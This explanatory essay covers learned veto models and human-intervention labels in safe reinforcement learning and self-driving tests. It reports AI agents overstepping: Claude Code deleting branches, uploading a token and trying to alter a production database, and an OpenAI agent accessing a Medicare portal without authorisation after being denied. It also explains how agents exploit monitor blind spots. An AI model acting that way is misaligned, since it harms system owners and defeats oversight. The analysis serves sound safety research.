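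Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ways of dying equally often and the Blocker stops 999 of them, a miss rate of 0.1%. The agent then gives up the 999 that bring penalties and keeps trying the one that brings points. Every attempt now gets through, so the miss rate is 100%, even though the Blocker hasn't changed.

This requires both an error in the Blocker and a reward for exploiting it. In ordinary Pong, entering the forbidden zone brings no reward, so an agent would find an error only by accident. The catastrophe-loving agent was a harder test, but it had learned to enter the zone in a version of the game where nothing blocked it. It would have tried its usual route very often, rather than spending millions of frames searching for a way around the Blocker. There may also have been no way around the Blocker in Pong.

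The same problem arises when a classifier gives rewards instead of vetoes. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes robots that learn from a classifier trained to recognise success. A robot can exploit the classifier by reaching states that are unlike the training data and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. Preventing this from the outset would require examples of failure from the entire state space, which is rarely practical, so the robot instead queries the user about a modest number of states during training.

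An agent's search is also a poor way to estimate how many errors there are. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study that used learning agents to provoke collisions with a mobile robot, warns that an agent may keep finding one rewarding hazard and miss others, though in its own tests the variety of hazards was about the same as with random exploration. Fixing the error in the top right corner of Road Runner would have left an unknown number of others. Saunders and colleagues had seen agents find different exploits against an even earlier Blocker.

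### Why the held-out test gave no warning

The Blocker's held-out examples came from the same few hours of play as its training data, with the same inexperienced agent and the same overseers. The exploit appeared after 16 million frames, but the overseers had labelled only 20,000. If the exploit had a one in 16 million chance of appearing at each frame, the chance of seeing it anywhere in the labelled frames was about one in 800, and it was lower still in the held-out portion.

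Held-out tests of rare dangers are also small. Pong had 120 danger labels, so testing on a fifth of them (an invented share) would use only 24. A Blocker that misses one catastrophe in ten would still catch all 24 about 8% of the time, even if the agent never changed.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reports how a Blocker did both in a held-out test and during the agent's training. The agent had to cross a small island without entering the water. A person blocked bad moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then the Blocker took over. With 1,000 steps of data from an ordinary trial-and-error agent, the Blocker caught 96% of the dangerous moves in the held-out test. During training, however, the agent entered the water 157 times, not much better than the 188 times without a Blocker.

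Prakash and colleagues do not explain the gap. Repeated attempts could account for it, because even a low miss rate per attempt can lead to many catastrophes if the agent keeps trying. If the Blocker misses 4% of dangerous moves, 157 catastrophes would require about 3,900 attempts, which is only about three per episode over 1,200 episodes.

The same explanation fails for the second system, whose agent planned ahead with a learned model of the environment. Its Blocker caught 100% of dangerous moves in the held-out test after the same 1,000 steps, yet the agent still entered the water 22 times. A Blocker with a true miss rate of zero would have stopped every attempt, however many the agent made. The test was probably too small, or the agent later reached states that the test didn't represent, although the person may also have missed a few moves early on.

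Prakash and colleagues think the second Blocker did better in testing because the planning agent explored more randomly, which gave the Blocker a better spread of examples. With 1,000 steps of data, the second Blocker's accuracy was 89%, compared with 78% for the other. This suggests that where the agent goes during oversight can matter a good deal even when the number of labelled steps stays the same.

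Classifiers can also fail outside their validation data even when no agent has learned to exploit them. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that included judging whether records of AI behaviour were safe. One network scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test data. The paper calls this drop the "validation illusion".

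A more informative test looks at what the trained agent does. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this for a learned "hazard critic", which judges whether an action is safe. The critic had passed a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions that the trained policies carried out. Some of these errors may come from the policy rather than the critic, because whether a step counted as unsafe also depended on what the agent did next. The drawback of using this test for real hazards is that the agent has to carry out the dangerous actions before anyone can count them.

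### The cost of waiting for danger

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as C = t × ρ × N_cat, where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and N_cat is the number of danger labels the Blocker needs. If the supervisor is always watching and recognises every danger, ρ equals 1/v, where v is the visit rate.

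In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. An overseer who started with an agent that cautious would need 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to collect 120 labels.

A safer agent produces fewer danger labels per hour of supervision. The Pong overseer got about 27 labels an hour from the new agent, but would have got one every 22 hours from the experienced one. Someone who switches to a new agent still needs a Blocker that recognises the hazard, though.

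Self-driving cars show the same trend. According to Evans's slides, Google's cars drove 1,244 miles per intervention in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016, while Nissan's went from 14 to 246. Fewer interventions are good for passengers, but people have to supervise many more miles to collect the same number of examples.

The formula uses a single ρ for all dangers, which hides the rare ones. In the previous section's invented log, the flooded underpass produced about 8 danger labels per million steps. Collecting 120 labels there would take about 15 million steps, while the busy crossing would supply that many within 150,000.

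Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, 2017 agents might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that when new situations arise late, either the human has to watch the whole time or the system has to detect them and bring the human back.

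When the dangers appear early, a learned veto model can save a lot of human supervision time. In a 2018 summary of the Atari work, Saunders and colleagues report labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in 4 hours, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At that labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The agent acted on only every fourth frame, which may explain the difference. The summary covers Pong and Space Invaders but not Road Runner.

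Researchers can also reduce the human time needed by making danger more frequent. The 2017 paper suggests using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues took a milder approach in simulation. They sometimes started the agent near an obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. The overseer needed about 0.1 seconds per judgement, and the oversight phases took about 3 to 5 hours.

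### Later tests

Later experiments support the 2017 successes with simple hazards that an agent can avoid at the last moment, but they give little reason to expect similar success with complicated ones. Xu and colleagues rebuilt the original method for five simulated control tasks, and it worked well on only one.

The most informative comparison is between two versions of a game in which a puck must reach a target without touching an obstacle. The original method worked when the puck could stop in a single step but failed when it needed about 13 steps to stop from the same top speed. The overseer had labelled only the obstacle as unsafe, so the Blocker learned to block actions when it was already too late for the puck to brake.

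Xu and colleagues' own system used the same kind of Blocker but applied it to states predicted several steps ahead, and it caused almost no catastrophes in either version. Its penalties and exploration method also differed, so looking ahead may not be the only reason it did better. Still, the result suggests that a Blocker can recognise a hazard and fail to prevent it because its labels mark the crash but not the states leading up to it. Timing is still difficult for newer systems. *StepSafe* (2026), a learned monitor that decides when to stop an AI agent, halts 59.1% of unsafe runs just before the irreversible action.

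The Atari Blockers were tiny by current standards. The one for Pong had two image-processing layers with four filters each. A large modern network has already learned a lot about images and text, so it might need fewer danger labels, which would lower N_cat. But it wouldn't lower ρ, because a better network can't make a cautious agent run into danger more often.

Prior knowledge has not made human interventions easy to predict, either. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an AI agent on 400 web tasks, and trained language models to predict when a person would step in. The best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Its other scores imply that it caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. The training data contained about 156 interventions,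 more than the 120 danger labels that were enough in Pong.

Predicting these interventions differs from recognising hazards, because people stepped in to express a preference or deal with an awkward menu as well as to correct mistakes. Guo and colleagues also left out a group of users who never intervened, since there was nothing to predict. That choice would matter for a safety model, because those users may have had well-behaved agents or may not have been paying attention.

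Imitating people also works poorly when they approve nearly everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask the user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject only 3% of these requests. In a test described by hyrax.dev, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937. A veto model trained on those people's decisions would have learned from 910 dangerous commands labelled "safe".

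Anthropic now lets the classifier decide in place of the user by default on several of its plans. Unlike the 2017 Blocker, the classifier works from written rules about what to block, but it faces the same trade-off over thresholds. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that the classifier's first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which the assistant had overstepped. Adding a second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

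That set had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 made-up attempts to smuggle out data, the full system missed 5.7%. Some of the difference may be because real overstepping takes many forms, while the made-up attempts all involved smuggling out data. Anthropic mentions past incidents in which a model deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database.

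## Which dangers do human supervisors see and act on?

The number of danger labels a hazard gets depends heavily on r, the probability that a watching supervisor recognises it in time. In the invented log, r was 0.9 at the busy crossing and 0.01 at the garage exit. Researchers who test learning methods in simulation often need to simulate the supervisor too, so they must write a rule for when people step in. Different researchers' rules imply very different values of r for the same hazard.

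### Four rules for when people intervene

Teegavarapu and colleagues compare two rules for when a supervisor intervenes. One, from an earlier method called RLIF, sets a threshold on how bad the robot's current action is. The other, their own, is based on recent progress. *MILE* uses a probit model, a standard way of turning a difference in value into the probability of a choice. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assume that supervisors have a "safe set" in mind and step in when a robot leaves it.

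| Model | When the supervisor intervenes | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | If Q(s, a_best) − Q(s, a) > δ | The robot's action is much worse than the best one |
| Probit | With probability Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c) | The supervisor's own action beats what they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort |
| Safe set | If V_S(x) + w ≤ μ | The robot seems close to the point where it can no longer avoid an obstacle |
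| Progress | With probability α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, otherwise with probability β | The robot has got little closer to its goal over the last k steps |

Q(s, a) is the future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. V(s) is the future reward it can expect from state s if it acts well from then on. Researchers choose the threshold δ or fit it to data.

In the probit rule, a_h is what the supervisor would do, a_r is what they think the robot might do, and E averages over those possibilities. The effort of taking over is c, and Φ turns the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In *MILE*'s example, a robot arm moves towards a glass jar. The values used here are invented: steering away and slowing down are each worth 5, hitting the jar is worth 1, and c is 1. A supervisor who thinks the robot is equally likely to slow down or hit the jar expects a value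 of 3. This is 2 less than the value of steering away, and subtracting c leaves 1, so the probability of intervening is Φ(1), or 84%. If the supervisor is 90% sure that the robot will slow down, the probability drops to 27%. With a plastic jar, where a collision might be worth 4, the probability is 31% even if the supervisor thinks a collision is as likely as slowing down.

In the safe-set rule, V_S(x) is the supervisor's estimate of how far the robot can still stay from every obstacle, starting from state x. The margin μ is extra caution, and w is random error in the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor who believes that a delivery robot needs three metres to stop, and who wants one metre to spare, will intervene when it is four metres from the kerb, even if it can actually stop in one.

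For the progress rule, suppose the only reward is for completing the task, and each step of delay reduces that reward's value by 1%. A robot 100 steps from its goal is in a state worth about 0.37. Ten steps later, if it has kept moving, the value is about 0.40. If it has been stuck against a wall, the value is still 0.37, and the supervisor is more likely to step in. The probabilities α and β allow for supervisors who ignore a stall or interrupt a robot that is doing well.

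These rules make different predictions for the garage exit, where cars reverse out from behind a hedge. The action threshold predicts an intervention, because driving on is much worse than stopping. But that calculation uses the true value of driving on, which supervisors can't know if they don't know about the cars. *MILE* has the same problem, because it assumes that people know the true rewards when they choose their own actions, apart from some noise. McPherson and colleagues assume that the ideal supervisor never lets a robot go beyond the point where it can avoid harm. That is reasonable for their purpose of reducing needless interventions, but it rules out missed hazards.

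The progress rule predicts that supervisors will usually let the robot through, because it is moving steadily towards its destination. Adding a collision penalty to V would change this prediction less than one might expect. V is calculated assuming good driving from each moment on, so V can keep rising until the robot is too close to the exit to stop.

### Eight people and a simulated robot arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues based the progress rule on a pilot study of eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The participants watched two camera views and could take over with a hand controller.

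The researchers also trained a separate, successful policy for each task and used it to estimate Q and V. They compared steps where people intervened with steps where people did not. The value of the robot's action, as a fraction of the value of the best action, was almost the same in both groups. Recent progress distinguished the groups better, because interventions tended to follow a period in which V had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

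They then tested three rules on held-out data. The scores of a rule that guesses at random imply that people intervened on about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The other figures follow from the reported precision and recall:

| Rule | Steps flagged per 1,000 | Interventions caught, of 84 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| Action threshold | 331 | 38 | 293 |
| Recent progress | 290 | 51 | 239 |

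The progress rule caught more interventions with fewer false alarms, but five out of six of its alarms were false, and it missed 33 of the 84 interventions. People evidently respond to other things as well. The comparison may also slightly favour the progress rule, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the data used to tune k and δ and the test data as held-out, without making clear that they were different data.

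In another check, four people supervised six learning methods on two of the tasks. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule ranked the six methods in the same order as the real ones. This is good evidence that the rule can stand in for people when researchers compare learning methods on tasks like these.

The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about danger. It had eight participants, which they acknowledge is a small sample. They also write that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If participants were instructed to do this, the instruction partly explains the result. More importantly, the tasks tested competence. Only success was rewarded, so a reckless movement that worked scored as well as a careful one, and the estimated values contained no information about harm. The study could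 show that people help a struggling robot, but not whether they would stop a capable one that was about to hurt someone.

### Novices and experienced operators

Experience might help supervisors notice problems that are less obvious than a stalled robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. The robot was supposed to cover as much ground as possible within a time limit. Eleven of the supervisors were novices, eleven had intermediate knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced.

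The researchers recorded four runs so that everyone saw the same robot behaviour. Each run contained a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel or beside an obstacle after struggling with a slope. Participants could intervene once per run by setting a new point for the robot to drive to, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next. They measured timing against a baseline of ten seconds after the robot became stuck at the failure point.

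Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They mostly described obvious signs: the robot had stopped, was close to a wall, or was going over ground it had already covered. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover and stepped in when they judged its route inefficient or saw that it had failed. The overall difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.006, but the evidence is probably weaker than that because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four. Which run people were watching had a larger effect than their expertise (partial eta squared of 0.31 versus 0.10).

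Waiting helped in this study. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnels after interventions by experienced and intermediate operators than it did on its own, but not after interventions by novices. Yet novices rated their confidence about as high as experienced operators did (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10), though only 19 participants answered that question. Giving more weight to labels from confident supervisors would therefore not have favoured the more effective ones.

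Waiting a few extra seconds matters little when a robot is stuck against a wall, but could be too long when it is rolling towards a road. The study did not test such hazards, so it doesn't show whether experienced operators would wait too long or recognise the danger sooner.

One of the four runs came closer to testing whether people notice problems that have no obvious sign. The robot moved without serious trouble for most of the run. Near the end, it reached an intersection and went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The number who missed it is unclear because anyone who had already intervened never saw that part of the run. The mistake also caused only a delay.

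Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Such requests would be useful when the robot can detect that it is stuck, but not when it misclassifies a garage exit as ordinary pavement, because it would then detect no problem.

### Can smooth progress hide a hazard?

If supervisors usually intervene because a robot has stalled, their interventions will under-label hazards that it approaches quickly and smoothly. Suppose they intervene on 50% of visits to a dangerous place when the robot stalls there (α = 0.5) and on 2% when it drives straight through (β = 0.02). Both rates are invented. Over 1,000 visits, the log would get about 500 danger labels if the robot always stalls, but only about 20 if it always drives through, although the place is equally dangerous. A veto model trained on the second log would estimate the danger at 2%.

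The experiment by McPherson and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the strongest version of this argument. Participants watched simulated vehicles drive towards an obstacle and decided when to intervene to prevent a crash. The vehicles moved at a constant speed, so they never stalled. People intervened anyway, and in 397 of 440 cases (about 90%) they did so while the vehicle could still turn away. That figure may be slightly high because the researchers excluded anyone whose interventions implied too much faith in the vehicles' agility, and their results cover 11 of the 12 participants.

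So people don't need to see a robot stall if the hazard is in plain view and they know to look for it. The Pong overseers in *Trial without Error* were in a similar position, since they had chosen the forbidden zone themselves. The argument is more convincing for hazards with no visible sign, like the garage exit. There, the robot's behaviour may be the only cue a supervisor gets, and a robot that drives on without hesitating gives no cue.

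Researchers could test this with a simulated garage exit that they know is dangerous but the supervisors do not. In half of the recorded runs the robot would approach steadily, and in the other half it would pause for reasons unrelated to the cars. Another set of runs would use a hazard in plain view. The supervisors' job would be to prevent harm, with no reward for speed. Both kinds of approach would have to show the exit for the same length of time, because a pause also gives people longer to think. Fatigue and slow reactions also lower r, so the researchers would need to mix the two kinds of run evenly across each session.

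Suppose supervisors stop the hesitant robot at the hidden exit on 50% of visits and the steady one on 30%. About 90 visits of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though more visits would be needed if each person supplied several. The argument would gain support if the gap were large at the hidden exit and small at the visible hazard. If supervisors missed the hidden exit equally often with both robots, they would be missing it because it is hidden, and the robot's progress would have little effect.

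The researchers would also have to ask people why they intervened, as Jiang and colleagues did after each run. A supervisor who stops a robot only because it has paused labels the exit as dangerous without noticing the danger. The label is correct by luck, and it would be missing from later logs if engineers trained the robot not to pause.

### People who supervise software agents

Users of AI agents that operate websites also respond to stalls. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people often took over because the agent was repeating itself or had got stuck on a menu. They also intervened when it clicked the wrong thing or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Sometimes they stopped it before it made a mistake, especially one they could not undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. If people respond to hazards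 in the same way, they are least likely to label the first visits to an unfamiliar one.

The web study had only 20 participants, but there is far more data on programmers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used coding agents on public projects, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is a request and the agent's response to it. In another 45.7%, they objected afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

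If each prompt starts one turn, 4.5% of turns is about 10,000 interruptions, or one for every 200 agent actions. Users corrected the agent about ten times as often after it had finished as while it was working, so a log that recorded only interruptions would leave out most of what they disliked. Correcting the agent afterwards is usually good enough for code, because a programmer can discard a bad edit before saving it to the project, but it would not be good enough for an action that takes effect at once.

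A security flaw can be dangerous without causing a stall, since a program with a serious flaw may run perfectly well. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line in this code as in code that people wrote. Yet users kept 65% of what the agent wrote in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better suited to these tasks, or that users may have checked it less carefully.

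These figures are consistent with the idea that users miss dangers in work that seems to be going well, but they don't establish it, because they compare whole sessions, which differ in many ways besides how closely anyone was watching. Comparing individual turns would be a better test. If users objected much less often to turns that introduced a security flaw than to turns that produced a visible error, that would be direct evidence of selective recognition. The programmers had also chosen to publish their logs, so other users may behave differently.

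A danger can go unrecognised for weeks. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June 2026 and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September.

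OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past agent activity. It told Information Age that it had begun this review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's investigation will examine why its own systems also failed to detect the breach.

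The known harm was small. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. It is unclear whether anyone was watching the agent at the time, so either the second or the third condition for a label may have failed. The agent was researching public spending on medicine. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* describes the work as an internal evaluation. The portal had denied the agent some of the information it was looking for. The agent probably looked as though it was making progress when it carried on, whereas it would have looked stuck if it had stopped.

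A log like the delivery robot's, which stores a 0 whenever nobody intervenes, would have recorded the breach as safe for those 54 days. A later review can correct such a label, but reviewers have to separate harmful actions from harmless ones that look similar. The Australian prime minister said the agent might also have interacted with three other government websites. According to Information Age, his deputy said those visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information.

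## What happens to near-misses that drew no intervention?

A supervisor either intervenes or doesn't, and harm either would or would not have followed if nobody had acted. That makes four cases, but the log has only two labels:

| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes | Prevented accident, label 1 | Stop that turned out to be unnecessary, label 1 |
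| Nobody intervenes | Accident, label 0 | Ordinary safe driving or a near-miss, label 0 |

An intervention cuts off the events that would have shown whether it was needed. When nobody intervenes, the log gives a near-miss a 0, the same label as a quiet trip along an empty pavement. An accident without an intervention also gets a 0, but it usually leaves other evidence that engineers can use to correct the label, such as damage or a police report, while a near-miss may leave none.

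Near-misses can greatly outnumber accidents. At the garage exit in the invented log, supervisors intervened on 9 of 1,000 dangerous visits. If the reversing driver notices the robot and brakes 99% of the time, the 991 visits without an intervention would include about 10 collisions and 981 near-misses. There would be a 91% chance that none of the nine interventions prevented a collision. Someone who judged the interventions by what would have happened without them would probably call all nine unnecessary, although the supervisors were right that each visit was dangerous.

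### How people judge a lucky escape

A near-miss can also change how the supervisor sees the hazard. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organizations find it harder to learn from near-misses than from obvious failures. They suggest that managers count a near-miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards, even if the risk they would calculate from statistics is unchanged. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave one group a paragraph of near-miss information that the comparison group did not receive.

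Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied cases such as a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. They define a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. According to their summary, quoted in security writer Bruce Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazardous situations and make riskier decisions. The effect is not universal, and the researchers also tried to explain when a near-miss leads people to act. Two of the three also wrote the 2008 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

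A supervisor can reasonably feel slightly safer after a harmless pass, but relaxing noticeably after just one is an overreaction. Suppose the supervisor thinks that a certain place causes a collision on either 1 in 10 visits or 1 in 100, and considers the two rates equally likely. The estimated risk is then 5.5% per visit. One harmless pass should lower it only to 5.3%, because such a pass is nearly as likely at the more dangerous rate (90%) as at the safer one (99%).

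If robot supervisors react in this way, each near-miss they see makes them less likely to intervene at the next one, so the later zeros at a hazard are less reliable than the earlier ones. But the experiments tested decisions such as how to prepare for a storm, while a supervisor watching a video has only seconds to react. It is an open question whether the effect is as strong for such quick decisions.

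### How training methods interpret silence

Veto models are usually trained to treat a state as safe if the human did not intervene. Saunders and colleagues trained their Blocker to minimize cross-entropy, an error measure that equals −log(1 − p) for a state labelled 0 (safe), where p is the model's estimate of the danger. For a near-miss with this label, the error is 2.3 if the Blocker estimates a danger probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if it estimates 0.1. Training therefore pushes the Blocker to underestimate the danger of near-misses that drew no intervention.

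Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, counts a near-miss as "good enough" unless the supervisor happens to take over soon afterwards.

*MILE* treats the absence of an intervention as evidence, using a model of when people intervene. The method predicts the probability of an intervention at every step, and training lowers that probability if none occurred. Training can do this by changing either of two networks, one that represents what a good action would be and one that represents what the supervisor expected the robot to do. The absence of an intervention can therefore mean that the robot was doing well, or only that the supervisor trusted it.

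The difference can be large. In the example of the robot arm that moves towards a jar, with the invented values from the previous section, an engineer does not know whether the jar is glass or plastic and considers both equally likely. If the supervisor thinks the robot is as likely to hit the jar as to slow down, the probability of silence is 16% for glass and 69% for plastic. Silence then raises the probability of plastic from 50% to 81%. If the supervisor is 90% sure that the robot will slow down, the probability of silence is 73% for glass and 82% for plastic. Silence then raises the probability of plastic only to 53%, so it is very weak evidence of safety when the supervisor trusts the robot.

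In simulated tests on four tasks, *MILE* matched or beat five other methods after 15 episodes of supervision. However, the simulated supervisors followed *MILE*'s own rule for when to intervene, so the method's assumption about what not intervening means was exactly right in these tests.

### Correcting for unlabelled dangers

Another approach treats every 0 as unlabelled. Statisticians call this *learning from positive and unlabelled data*. The 1s are known dangers, and the 0s are a mixture of safe steps and dangers that nobody labelled.

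Assume for now that supervisors never stop a robot needlessly. A step then gets a 1 only if it is dangerous and a supervisor catches it, so

P(label) = P(danger) × P(label | danger).

If supervisors catch the same share c of every kind of danger, the last term is c, and dividing by it gives

P(danger) = P(label) / c.

This works well when supervisors miss dangers at random. Suppose they recognise every danger they see but watch only a random 30% of steps, so c is 0.3. A veto model would give a state that is certainly dangerous an output of 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Dividing that output by 0.3 gives the correct probability of 1.

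The correction fails at the garage exit because no single c fits both the exit and the busy crossing. The label rate at the exit is 0.009, so an engineer who assumes that c is 0.9 gets a danger probability of 0.01, when the true figure is 1. The correct c for this hazard is 0.009, but applying that to the crossing, where the label rate is 0.81, would give an impossible probability of 90.

Estimating c from the log does not solve the problem. One way is to average the veto model's output over the steps with danger labels, since those are known dangers. The invented log has about 827 such steps, of which 810 come from the busy crossing and only 9 from the garage exit, so the estimate is about 0.8. It mostly reflects the hazards that supervisors are good at recognising, because those get labelled. With this value, the garage exit still gets a danger probability of only 0.011.

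Dividing by a constant also leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the garage exit would still rank far below the busy crossing. With c at 0.9, the division has the same effect as lowering the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.45.

Engineers could estimate a separate c for each kind of place by having someone review a random sample of its zeros. If a reviewer who knows about hidden exits watched 50 uneventful passes and marked all 50 as dangerous, the engineers would learn that the zeros there were useless as evidence of safety. The reviewer should probably see the video only up to the moment the robot commits to the pass, because a harmless ending may make a pass look safer than it was. The method requires a reviewer who can recognise dangers the supervisors missed.

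### Simulating what a takeover prevented

When someone did intervene, simulation can partly recover what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, a driverless taxi company, did this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. A trained operator sat at the wheel and could take over at any time.

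For each takeover, Waymo used the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data to simulate what the same software version would have done over the next few seconds. It checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road. An overlap doesn't prove that there would have been a collision, because other people might have behaved differently. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and keeps driving. In the simulation, the car continues to slow and is hit by the vehicle behind, which never had to brake in reality. In such cases, Waymo replaced the other vehicle's recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo estimated how severe the impact would have been.

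Over the operators' miles and another 65,000 driverless miles, there were 20 actual contacts and 27 further takeovers that ended in contact in simulation. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse if the operator had not taken over, so Schwall and colleagues count them as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Eight were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those happened only in simulation. A record of real crashes would have left out those five, including the worst of the eight, in which another car turned left across the Waymo's path.

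More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. If that share applies to the same miles, the 29 simulated contacts came from more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of takeovers were for safety reasons, so a veto model trained on all of them would learn mainly about takeovers made for other reasons.

The results also depend on what the simulation assumes about other people. In one late-night case, a car drove towards the Waymo in the wrong lane. In simulation the Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted. If it had assumed an alert driver, the takeover might have counted as unnecessary.

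This method starts from takeovers, so it does not find near-misses that drew no intervention. Engineers could extend it by simulating small changes to uneventful trips. If a car backed out of the garage two seconds after a robot had passed, they could simulate the car leaving two seconds earlier and see whether the two collide. But if the log contains no car backing out near a robot, engineers would have to think of that case and add the car themselves.

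### California's disengagement reports

Companies can use the same kind of simulation to discard danger labels. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report *disengagements*, in which the automated mode ended because of a technical failure or because safety required the driver to take over. In the first reports, covering September 2014 to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements over 424,000 miles, according to Fast Company's *California Reveals How Many Times Humans Had To Take Over Self-Driving Cars*. The car handed over control in 272 of them, and the driver decided to take over in the other 69.

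Google's drivers took over on their own initiative "many thousands of times". Google replayed each case in a simulator and reported only those it considered justified, arguing that the rules required no more. Even if there were only 3,000 such takeovers, the public record would include about 2% of them.

Many of the omitted takeovers were no doubt routine, but a replay that produces a single outcome can make a correct intervention look needless. If the car had a 5% chance of crashing in each of 100 takeovers, simulating each one once would produce about 5 crashes. An engineer who kept only those cases would discard about 95 correct danger labels. Simulating each case 1,000 times, with different reaction times for the other drivers, would show a risk of about 5% in all 100. Waymo's 2020 results also used models that gave one response to each situation, which Schwall and colleagues chose for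 simplicity. They note that probabilistic methods could capture a range of responses.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published its latest disengagement reports in February 2026. They cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), calculated the miles per disengagement for three companies:

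| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Zoox's cars may drive better than Nuro's, but the figures also depend on the routes and on how readily the drivers take over. A company whose drivers let near-misses pass would look safer than one whose drivers stepped in early.

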